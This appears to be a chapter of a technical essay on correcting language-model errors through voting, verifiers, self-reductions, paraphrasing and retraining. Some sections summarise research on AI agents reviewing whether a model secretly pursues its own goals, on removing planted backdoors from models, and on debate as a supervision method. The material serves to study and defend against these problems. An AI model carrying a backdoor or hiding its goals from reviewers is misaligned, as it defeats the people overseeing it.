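A model that answers a question wrongly may get it right on the next attempt. To benefit, a system has to sample many answers and choose one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a verifier to find a correct one. These two methods have different limits.

### Majority voting with two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one with probability p > 1/2, independently each time. A vote over n answers, with n odd, fails when fewer than half of them are right. A particular sequence of answers with k right ones has probability p^k(1 − p)^(n−k). If k is below n/2, this is less than (p(1 − p))^(n/2), because each right answer that replaces a wrong one makes the sequence more probable. There are at most 2ⁿ such sequences, so the probability that the vote is wrong is at most

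2ⁿ(p(1 − p))^(n/2) = (1 − 4(p − 1/2)²)^(n/2) ≤ exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²).

The last step uses the fact that 1 − z is never more than e^(−z). The table compares this bound with the exact chances.

| Answers sampled | Vote is right, p = 0.6 | Bound on the error, p = 0.6 | Vote is right, p = 0.5 | Vote is right, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% | 50% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 13% | 50% | 2% |
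| 501 | 99.9997% | 0.004% | 50% | 0.0003% |

At p = 0.5 voting has no effect. At p = 0.4 the bound applies to the wrong answer, which becomes more likely to win as the number of votes grows.

According to the bound, ln(1/ε)/(2(p − 1/2)²) votes are enough to bring the error below ε. For an error of 1%, that is about 230 votes at p = 0.6 and 23,000 at p = 0.51. This is why the definition of BPP can use any constant above one half in place of 2/3.

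### Voting with many possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. Let p be the probability of the right answer and q the probability of the most common wrong answer, with p > q. To compare the right answer with one wrong answer, score each vote +1 for the right answer, −1 for that wrong answer and 0 for anything else. The wrong answer can tie or win only if the total over n votes is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a general form of the bound above, limits the probability of this to exp(−n(p − q)²/2). With K possible wrong answers, the vote fails with probability at most K times this bound.

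Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time. With 200 votes, the chance of failure is below 3%. If the model instead gave one wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer would almost always win.

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling and measured it using answers other researchers had already collected. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH-500 harder competition problems.

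| Model and benchmark | Samples per question | One answer | Vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, voting stopped improving after about 64 samples. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the questions, so more than half of the vote's successes came from questions on which the right answer was the most common one but not a majority. On the questions the vote got wrong, the right answer usually appeared among the 256 samples, but a wrong answer was more common.

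### Coverage and its ceiling

Coverage, or pass@n, is the share of questions for which at least one of n answers is right. It is the accuracy a system would reach with a perfect verifier. Since the chance of n failures on question x is (1 − p(x))ⁿ,

pass@n = 1 − average of (1 − p(x))ⁿ.

As n grows, the chance that every sampled answer is wrong falls to zero for any question with p(x) > 0, so coverage tends to 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of questions the model never solves. The imagined model Split is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, so its coverage is 60% at every n.

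For a real model, π₀ is hard to estimate. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples, but in practice the number of samples is limited. The smallest family of models they tested, Pythia, solved none of the programming problems in the CodeContests benchmark in 10,000 attempts at each. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a success probability of up to about 0.03% on any one problem.

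Even when π₀ is zero, coverage usually rises more slowly than it would if every question had the average success probability. Suppose a model has an average accuracy of 50%. If every question has p(x) = 0.5, ten samples leave one question in 1,024 unsolved. If the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, n samples leave 1/(n + 1) of the questions unsolved. Reaching one in 1,024 takes 1,023 samples in that case, because the questions that remain tend to have low p(x).

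Bay and Yearick describe this spread as a correlation. Two answers to the same question tend to be both right or both wrong, because the question is equally hard for both. The correlation ρ is the variance of p(x) between questions divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average accuracy. It is 0 when all questions are equally hard and 1 for Split. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH. The U-shaped curve that Wang fitted to other models' success probabilities implies ρ = 1/2, which is within that range.

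With that curve, the share of unsolved questions eventually shrinks like n^(−s). Halving that share takes about three times as many samples when average accuracy is 60%, and 13 times as many when it is 27%.

The correlation does not mean that one answer influences the next. Across five sessions on MATH-500, the probability of answering a given question correctly barely changed, and the estimated correlation within a question was 0.0007. The formula 1 − (1 − p(x))ⁿ should therefore work well for a fixed question with fixed sampling settings.

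### What high coverage does and does not establish

Brown and colleagues' results made repeated sampling a popular research topic. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers also tried selecting an answer by majority vote, with a reward model (a network trained to score answers), and with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

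Extra samples were much more useful where software could check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench with tests for each repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

In *Keep Guessing?* (2025), Yona, Honovich and colleagues questioned how much of the coverage came from solving the problems. They guessed answers to the same 128 MATH problems without reading them, using the most common answers in the benchmark's training set. A thousand guesses per problem covered 73% of the problems. Brown and colleagues had reported that Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, so the model covered fewer problems than blind guessing did with a tenth as many attempts.

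Llama-3-70B-Instruct did better than guessing, with 97% coverage after 1,000 samples. But ten samples followed by 990 guesses reached 91%. The comparison favours guessing somewhat, since the guesses are all different while a model often repeats answers. Even so, most of the model's advantage over guessing came from its first few samples.

How often correct answers came with valid reasoning also differed between models. Yona and colleagues read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found faulty reasoning in nine. Brown and colleagues had earlier checked 105 correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them. A right answer somewhere among thousands is therefore weak evidence that a model carries out a suitable algorithm, especially if the question has few plausible answers. On a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses have a 99.9% chance of including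 the right answer.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Most verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The system samples n answers and returns one of the accepted ones at random. Each sample is both right and accepted with probability τp, and accepted at all with probability τp + f(1 − p). The chance that the system returns a right answer is therefore

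[τp / (τp + f(1 − p))] × [1 − (1 − τp − f(1 − p))ⁿ].

More samples bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged, so accuracy cannot exceed the first factor. If the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, this limit is 99% for p = 0.5, 50% for p = 0.01 and 9% for p = 0.001. Most of the answers accepted on hard questions can therefore be wrong, even when the verifier seems reliable on easy ones.

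False acceptances do limited damage when there are few samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that they reduce average success by at most n times the average of f. If f averages 1%, ten samples lose at most ten percentage points. Rerunning the verifier on the same answer may not help, because the repeated verdicts are not independent. For example, a fixed set of tests will normally give the same result each time.

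Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming problems. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, then ran much more thorough tests to check which were correct. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

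Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For many weaker models, the programs that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of samples would let them match GPT-4o using those tests. Better tests would raise this limit, and it does not apply to proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. Further attempts are mostly on problems the model has not yet solved, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. For some models, though, the share of false positives grew slowly, and at low penalties many more attempts were worthwhile.

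Rejecting correct answers is less harmful, since the system can keep sampling. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected at least one solution that the benchmark listed as correct.

### Voting cannot remove a representation limit

A threshold circuit of constant depth can reproduce one forward pass. Sampling adds random choices, which might seem to give a vote over many single-pass answers more power. For yes-or-no problems, one can remove the randomness as follows:

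1. To sample a token, compare a random number with running totals of the token probabilities. A constant-depth threshold circuit can do this, so a sampled answer is the output of a circuit C(x, r), where x is the input and r a string of random bits.
2. For a vote, place polynomially many copies of C side by side, give each its own random bits and add a threshold gate. The depth is still constant.
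3. Suppose this vote is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input of n bits. By the voting bound, a majority of 13n independent votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2 × 13n/36), which is below 2⁻ⁿ.
4. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. For random bits chosen once and used on all of them, the expected number of wrong answers is therefore below one. Some choice of bits must give no wrong answers at all.
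5. Build that choice into the circuit. The result uses no randomness, has constant depth and polynomial size, and is right on every input of n bits.

The bits may differ for each n, and the argument gives no fast way to find them, so the problem is in the non-uniform version of TC0. The weights of a transformer can be equally arbitrary, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) treats a transformer with fixed weights as a non-uniform family of circuits. The same argument shows that P/poly contains BPP.

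If non-uniform TC0 does not contain NC1, voting on single-pass answers cannot solve the five-cup problem at every length. For any fixed accuracy above one half, such as two thirds, the vote will be right less often than that on some long lists. Like the limit on a single pass, this limit does not predict a failure at any particular length.

### One long chain or many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (2025) applies this reasoning to chains of thought. Its task is based on graph connectivity, or which points in a network have a path between them. A single chain of polynomial length can solve the task by starting at one point and listing each new point it can reach. But if constant-depth threshold circuits cannot solve every problem that needs only logarithmic memory, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length cannot guarantee an accuracy above one half by any fixed margin as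 networks grow.

In a maze, the gap can become exponential. Suppose the route to the exit passes 30 junctions, each with one passage that continues and one dead end. A chain that can turn back finds the exit after trying at most 60 passages, but a chain with room for only 30 has to pick the right passage at every junction, which happens about once in a billion attempts. Even with a perfect way to recognise the exit, it would take about a billion of these short chains to find what one chain twice as long can find.

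*Let Me Think!* limits its conclusions to the task it studies. Its experiments suggest a strategy of lengthening chains first and then drawing more samples, because once chains were long enough, lengthening them further helped little and more samples were a better use of computing time.

For some problems, no modest increase in chain length is enough. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth bounded by a power of log n can solve. By this definition the cup problem is parallel, although one pass probably cannot solve it at every length. For inherently serial problems, Xu and Sato's lower bound on chain length also holds for votes over polynomially many chains, which can be shown by fixing the random bits.

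### Voting on each step

Voting works better on execution errors, provided it happens early enough. If a model makes a mistake on one step in a hundred, a sample of complete 1,000-step answers will rarely include even one correct answer. But voting on each step can correct a mistake before the model builds on it.

Suppose the system samples each step until one answer leads by four votes. In the worst case, where every slip gives the same wrong answer, that answer wins with probability 1/(1 + 99⁴), or about one in 96 million. The system would complete all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly about 99% of the time, using about four samples per move. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reports that Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step Tower of Hanoi without error using this kind of vote on single-step tasks.

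The calculation assumes that slips are independent and that the most probable next step is always right. Anchan and Sen model the case where some failures affect every sample. If a step fails with probability ε, and a share ρ of these failures is common to every sample, no amount of sampling reduces the failure rate below ρε. With ε = 1% and ρ = 0.1, at least one step in a thousand still fails, which is too many for a run of a million steps to succeed. Voting on steps therefore cannot correct a learned shortcut that repeatedly gives the same wrong move.

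### Guessing solutions to hard problems

For a problem in NP, a verifier can check any proposed solution quickly, so random guessing eventually finds a solution if one exists. Suppose a 3-SAT formula with n variables has exactly one solution. Each guess is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so finding the solution takes 2ⁿ guesses on average. That is about a million guesses for 20 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100.

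A language model can do better than random guessing, but probably not well enough to make sampling efficient on every formula. Suppose its success probability on every solvable formula of length n were at least 1/n^c, for some fixed c. Then a few times n^c samples, each checked by the verifier, would almost certainly find a solution if there was one. This would be an efficient randomised algorithm for 3-SAT, so BPP would contain NP. If BPP does not contain NP, as most researchers believe, then for every c there are solvable formulas on which the model's success probability is below 1/n^c.

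The verifier must also be extremely reliable, because a long search gives it many chances to err. If it accepts one in every million wrong assignments, about half of the accepted guesses for the 20-variable formula will be wrong. Failed guesses also can't prove that a formula has no solution, however many there are.

For other intractable tasks, there may be no way to check an answer. An efficient model can predict the next bit of a secure pseudorandom sequence correctly only with a probability negligibly different from one half. If its advantage over guessing were 2⁻⁶⁴, a majority vote would need nearly 10³⁹ samples to reach an error of 1%, even if the errors were independent.

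### Different models make the same mistakes

Repeated answers from one model share its misconceptions, so one alternative is to ask several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

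The average model scored about 75%. If 15 models with that accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if all 15 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7%. The result therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer. Their conclusion that no unsupervised way of combining the models can recover the answer doesn't follow either, because the experiment tested only a vote in which all models count equally. A vote among the four best might do better, though choosing them requires some questions with known answers.

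Some shared errors came from the questions. One question included the option "thirty percent (10%)", and others depended on a document the models did not receive or on a ruling too recent for their training data. Models with different training could easily fail on these for the same reason. Their agreement then reflects missing information or a faulty test rather than a shared weakness in the models.

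Training also affects whether models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models in a pair chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, or if both were accurate overall. In the Colombian study, by contrast, models grouped by ability and not by developer. But that analysis counted matching correct answers as well as matching errors, so two accurate models would appear similar even if they made different errors.

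### When AI systems review each other's work

Many developers now use language models to judge other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their average verdict carries about as much information as the verdicts of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these ten judges, that number is 3.5, and it would stay below five however many judges with the same average correlation were added.

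In up to 28% of comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Hossain and colleagues also found that the average correlation is not enough to choose a voting method, because the best method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does.

Using another type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade texts against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training data, unstated grading conventions or disagreements among the human raters could explain this, but the study could not separate these causes.

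The same problem arises when AI systems check research. Suppose a model writes a paper with ten errors and a second model reviews it. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors independently, two remain. If the reviewer shares the misconceptions behind eight of the errors, at least those eight are likely to remain, and further reviews by copies of the reviewer will probably miss them too. In the terms used for verifiers, f is highest on the claims the author is most likely to get wrong.

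*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this to alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers may use AI agents to assess whether the next model is safe. The agents share weights, training data and methods, so their uncertainties are likely to be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

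Suppose the initial probability that the model is unsafe is 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability that it is unsafe to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, which would make all ten uninformative. If the results do not change that 10%, the remaining probability is about 5%, or fifty times as high, even if every paper reported its experiment correctly.

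Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but do not measure how strongly AI-written papers are correlated. They note that human researchers share biases too, and that groups of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them are correlated. Checks with different sources of error, such as proof checkers or repeated experiments, avoid part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' shared mistakes. That is practical for grading answers, but in alignment research there may be no safe way to check whether a conclusion is right before developers act on it.

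## Correcting errors by varying the question

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer to a question in every sample. But the model may answer other questions correctly, and for some functions those answers determine the correct answer to the original question.

### Self-correction for linear functions

Suppose a model has to give the last two digits of 7x for whole numbers x from 0 to 99. It is right on 90 of the 100 inputs, but for x = 58 it always answers 16 instead of 06. A user can avoid this error by picking a random number r, say 75, and asking about r and x + r instead. x + r is 133, or 33 without the hundreds digit. The model answers 25 for 75 and 31 for 33, and the difference is 06, the correct answer.

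The method works because the function is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and therefore

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Since r is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, so is x + r, whatever x is. Each of the two questions has a 10% chance of landing on an input the model gets wrong, so the estimate of f(x) is wrong at most 20% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with a new r each time and takes the most common result. By the majority-vote bound, 51 estimates give a wrong majority with probability at most exp(−2 × 51 × 0.3²), or about 0.0001, and the exact figure is below one in a million.

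A random self-reduction computes a function at one input from its values at other inputs, each uniformly random. In *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) used such reductions to build self-correctors, which turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is almost certainly right on every input.

For linear functions, the argument works as long as the model is wrong on fewer than 25% of inputs. The parity of a chosen set of bits is linear if adding r to x means flipping the bits of x where r has a 1. Training has trouble finding hidden parities, but a self-corrector could correct a model that got one right on 90% of strings. Parity also shows why the 25% limit cannot be higher in general. Two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so a model can differ from each of them on exactly a quarter, and no corrector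 could then tell which parity was the right one.

*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a corrector for multiplication that asks the model four questions per estimate. The corrector splits both factors at random, into x₁ + x₂ and y₁ + y₂, and adds the model's answers for x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. If the model is wrong on at most one product in 16, all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time. Repeating the process about 56 times brings the chance of a wrong final answer below 1%.

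The corrector has to do its own additions reliably, so it is useful only when those additions are much easier than computing the function. A system that can call a calculator for the additions could also use it to multiply.

Users can also check that a program is right often enough without knowing any correct answers. One test picks random x₁ and x₂ and checks that the program's answers for them add up to its answer for x₁ + x₂. A program that always answers 0 would pass, so a second test checks that the answer changes by the right amount when the input increases by 1. For modular multiplication, Warmbrand gives a version that almost always passes programs that are wrong on at most one input in 864 and rejects programs that are wrong on at least one in 16.

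### The permanent

The permanent of an n × n table of numbers is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. If the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 where a worker can do a job and a 0 where they can't, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. An efficient algorithm for the permanent could also be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

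The permanent is not linear, but Richard Lipton found a random self-reduction for it. All arithmetic is modulo a prime of at least n + 2. To find the permanent of a table X:

1. Choose a random table Y.
2. Ask the model for the permanent of X + tY for t = 1, 2, ..., n + 1.
3. Find the polynomial in t, of degree at most n, that passes through these n + 1 values.
4. Evaluate it at t = 0, where X + tY is X itself.

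Each product in the permanent multiplies n entries, and each entry of X + tY has the form x + ty, so the permanent is a polynomial in t of degree at most n. For every t in step 2, X + tY is equally likely to be any table. Here is an example modulo 11, with X = (1 2 / 3 4) and Y = (2 0 / 1 5):

| t | X + tY | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 2 / 4 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 2 / 5 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 2 / 6 8 | 2 |

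For any polynomial q of degree at most 2, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 6 − 9 + 2 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. The direct calculation, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3, also gives 10.

Zhao (2007), in *Complexity of Computation Lecture 16*, gives the proof for larger tables. If the model is wrong on fewer than 1/(3n + 3) of all tables, then all n + 1 answers are right with probability above 2/3, and repetition makes the result reliable. For 20 × 20 tables, the error rate must be below one in 63. The same method works for any polynomial, but a higher degree d requires more questions and a more accurate model. *Self-Correcting Polynomial Programs* (1996) cites a maximum error rate of 1/(4(d + 1)) and notes that polynomials of large degree need too many questions.

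### From worst-case to average-case hardness

If a feasible model were right on more than 1 − 1/(3n + 3) of tables at every size n, Lipton's method would turn it into an efficient randomised algorithm for all tables. So if the problem is hard in the worst case, meaning that no such algorithm exists, every feasible model must be wrong on at least 1/(3n + 3) of random tables at some size n.

The limit doesn't matter for small tables. The best known general methods need about n × 2ⁿ steps, which is only about 20 million for n = 20 but about 10³² for n = 100.

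RSA decryption has a random self-reduction that gives a much stronger limit. In a toy version with modulus 33 and public exponent 3, the number 5 encrypts to 26. To decrypt 26, an attacker can pick r = 2, which encrypts to 8, and multiply 26 by 8 to get 208, or 10 modulo 33. The attacker then asks the model to decrypt 10. The correct answer is also 10, and dividing it by 2 gives 5. Anyone can check this result by encrypting it, so the attacker does not need the model to be right most of the time. A model that could decrypt 1% of random messages would let the attacker decrypt any message in about 100 attempts on average. So if some messages under a given key are infeasible to decrypt, nearly all of them are.

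In *Pseudorandomness and Average-Case Complexity via Uniform Reductions*, Trevisan and Vadhan (2007) proved a similar link for EXP, the class of problems that algorithms can solve in exponential time. If efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in EXP, then on some of these problems they do barely better than a coin toss.

NP-complete problems probably have no such link, at least not through self-correctors that, like Lipton's, choose all their questions before they receive any answers. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) proved that if an NP-complete problem had a self-corrector of this kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, each containing the one before, and most complexity theorists think such a collapse is unlikely.

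### What self-correction requires

A self-corrector needs a known relation between the correct answer to x and the correct answers to other questions. This relation is a property of the task, so the user does not have to know how the model works or where it makes errors.

The model must also correctly answer a large enough share of the corrector's questions. High accuracy on ordinary questions does not guarantee this, because a model that correctly multiplies the numbers in school exercises may fail on random numbers of the same length.

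Finally, the model must not be able to treat the corrector's questions specially. Neither r nor x + r alone reveals anything about x, but a model that receives both in one conversation could subtract one from the other to recover x and repeat its usual error. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents this. The function the model computes must also stay fixed between questions. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) considers an opponent who changes up to t of a function's values after every query. Linearity tests can tolerate some of these changes, but earlier methods fail when t is too large.

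### Removing planted faults without finding them

A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in a model so that the model gives chosen answers on particular inputs while remaining accurate on average. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. The developer has secretly made it approve every return from people on a favoured list. Earlier work had shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors.

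Goldwasser and colleagues use random self-reductions to remove such faults without detecting them. Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of n measurements, each within a limited range. To estimate the output at an input x, they choose two random points that lie on a straight line with x, so that each point on its own is uniformly random. The model's answers at these points determine a line, which gives an estimate at x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers. The simpler method of asking about a random r and x − r fails because x − r may lie outside the permitted range and its distribution depends on x.

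The number of questions does not grow with n, whereas training a new linear model takes a number of examples proportional to n. But extending the line to x magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ of the ideal one, the model must be within δ/(20n) of the ideal on most inputs. With n = 100 measurements, its error on those inputs can be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the final answer.

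Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for functions such as shallow decision trees. All the methods assume that the correct labels nearly follow a function of the stated kind, and those for linear functions and polynomials also require a known distribution of inputs. A user can check a model's average accuracy with a few labelled examples, but it is much harder to tell whether tax fraud follows a suitable function. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

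### Paraphrasing a question

Most questions in ordinary language have no algebraic structure, but a user can still rephrase them. A good paraphrase has the same correct answer as the original, so the relation between the answers is known. The other requirements are harder to meet. All paraphrases of a question are about the same subject, so the model may get most of them wrong even if it answers 90% of all questions correctly. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably give that answer however the user words the question.

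Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same weakness in randomised smoothing, a defence that queries the model on inputs close to x. An attacker can corrupt all the inputs near x without noticeably reducing the model's average accuracy. A random self-reduction avoids this by spreading its queries over the whole range of inputs.

Some tasks, such as counting letters, lie between these extremes. Shuffling the letters of DEEPSEEK changes the tokens but not the number of Ds, so it might avoid an error tied to the original tokens. It would not help a model that miscounts the Ds in most arrangements of those letters.

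Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested paraphrases on 13 models and four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. They used deterministic decoding, so that only the wording could change the answer. Automatic checks removed paraphrases with a different meaning. In a sample of the remaining pairs, human annotators agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing. For up to 23% of questions, the majority result across all wordings differed from the result for the original wording. When models failed on the original wording, they often answered correctly in at least one other.

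A majority vote over the wordings was less accurate than the original wording in 39 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, and more accurate in only eight. On the factual questions, the vote counted all wrong answers as one group, so a vote between individual answers might have been somewhat more accurate. Still, a right answer to one wording is useful only if the user can recognise it, as with coverage in repeated sampling.

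Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase questions from SimpleQA, a factual benchmark, before answering them. Six gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from answering more questions.

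*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases increased, but variety alone does not favour the right answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the options in multiple-choice questions and kept the wording the model gave the highest probability. This raised the probabilities of right and wrong options by nearly the same factor.

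A model's errors on estimation questions can depend strongly on the question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million estimates of quantities from 15 open models. For the median model, error shared by all its answers to the same question accounted for about 91% of the variance in error. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced it by 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased on each question. Giving each copy of a model different reasoning instructions helped slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

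### Debate with a judge who makes systematic mistakes

Human judgement can be systematically wrong too. In debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two systems argue about a question too hard for a person to answer directly. They break it into smaller questions that a human judge can answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposes a version for a judge who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, where nobody knows which ones.

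Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark some of the possible questions for the judge, up to a fraction ε of them. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can choose the judge's answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still holds when the judge errs on any set of questions within that limit.

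This protects against the judge's mistakes because Bob could mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct them all. An argument that holds for every choice Bob could make also holds for this one, so it does not depend on a mistaken answer.

The rule can also prevent Alice from proving true statements. If her argument depends on ten particular questions, Bob may be able to mark all ten, because they are such a tiny share of all questions. A random self-reduction would strengthen her argument. To prove the value of a linear function at x, she could let the protocol choose r at random after Bob has marked his questions. Bob could then interfere with at most a fraction 2ε of the possible choices of r. Few disputes in ordinary language offer so many independent routes to the same answer. A commenter on the proposal raised a similar worry about whether a given program ever stops,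 since Bob could overwrite every relevant answer.

The proposal also has to specify the distribution of questions over which it measures ε. Unlike in a random self-reduction, this distribution isn't known in advance, because it depends on which questions the debaters ask. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Developers can observe the debaters' questions, but they still have to assume that the judge answers most of them correctly.

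Bob cannot list all the marked questions because there are too many. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to mark each question, resetting it each time to keep its answers consistent. Sampling questions from the chosen distribution would check that it does not mark too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, and the proposal does not solve this problem.

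Choosing ε is also difficult when nobody has the correct answers. One suggestion in the discussion is to have teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the judge's questions. Another is to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. But this would set ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by how often the judge is wrong.

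## Correcting errors by retraining

Unlike sampling more answers or rewording the question, retraining changes the model's weights, so it can replace a weak procedure with a better one if a better one exists and training can find it.

### Representation limits

Further training cannot fix errors caused by a limit on what a model can represent, such as the trigram model's confusion of "her mind" and "his mind". Developers have to add layers, let the model write more reasoning steps, or give it a tool instead.

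To answer the question about the profession of John's mother, a model with a single attention layer could first write the mother's name, then look up her profession in the next pass. A database query would return the answer directly.

Tools also reduce execution errors. To multiply two 20-digit numbers by long multiplication, a model must compute 400 single-digit products, but to use a calculator it only has to copy 40 digits. If it performs each of these operations correctly 99.9% of the time, it will copy all 40 digits correctly 96% of the time but compute all 400 products correctly only 67% of the time.

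Retraining is still part of these remedies, because the model has to learn when to write out its steps or call a tool. Developers also rarely know in advance that retraining alone won't fix an error, since the theorems about a single pass do not give the input length at which a real model must fail.

### Supervising the intermediate steps

Different data or supervision can sometimes overcome a learning limit. Extra labels on each edge, together with a new input order, did this for small transformers trained to find an edge in a list. The clearest theoretical example is the hidden parity problem, where gradients from final answers alone contain almost no information about which bits determine the answer. Wies and colleagues proved in 2023 that recurrent networks can learn hidden parities if the training data include intermediate results, and Kim and Suzuki extended the proof to transformers.

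Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025) describe the method in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*. If each bit is +1 or −1, the parity is the product of the relevant bits. With eight relevant bits among sixteen, the chain of thought has seven steps. Four steps multiply pairs of bits, two multiply pairs of those results, and the last multiplies the remaining two to give the parity. At each step during training, the model receives the correct values of all earlier steps, and the loss includes its error on every step.

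The model now has to find the right pair of tokens for each step instead of the right subset of bits. With 30 bits, there are 435 pairs but about a billion subsets. The gradient identifies the pair as follows:

1. At the start, attention gives every earlier token the same weight.
2. The update to the weight of token j at a given step depends on the average, over the training examples, of the step's correct value times token j times another token.
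3. If these two tokens are the right pair, their product equals the correct value, so the average is 1. For any other pair it is 0 when the bits are uniformly random.
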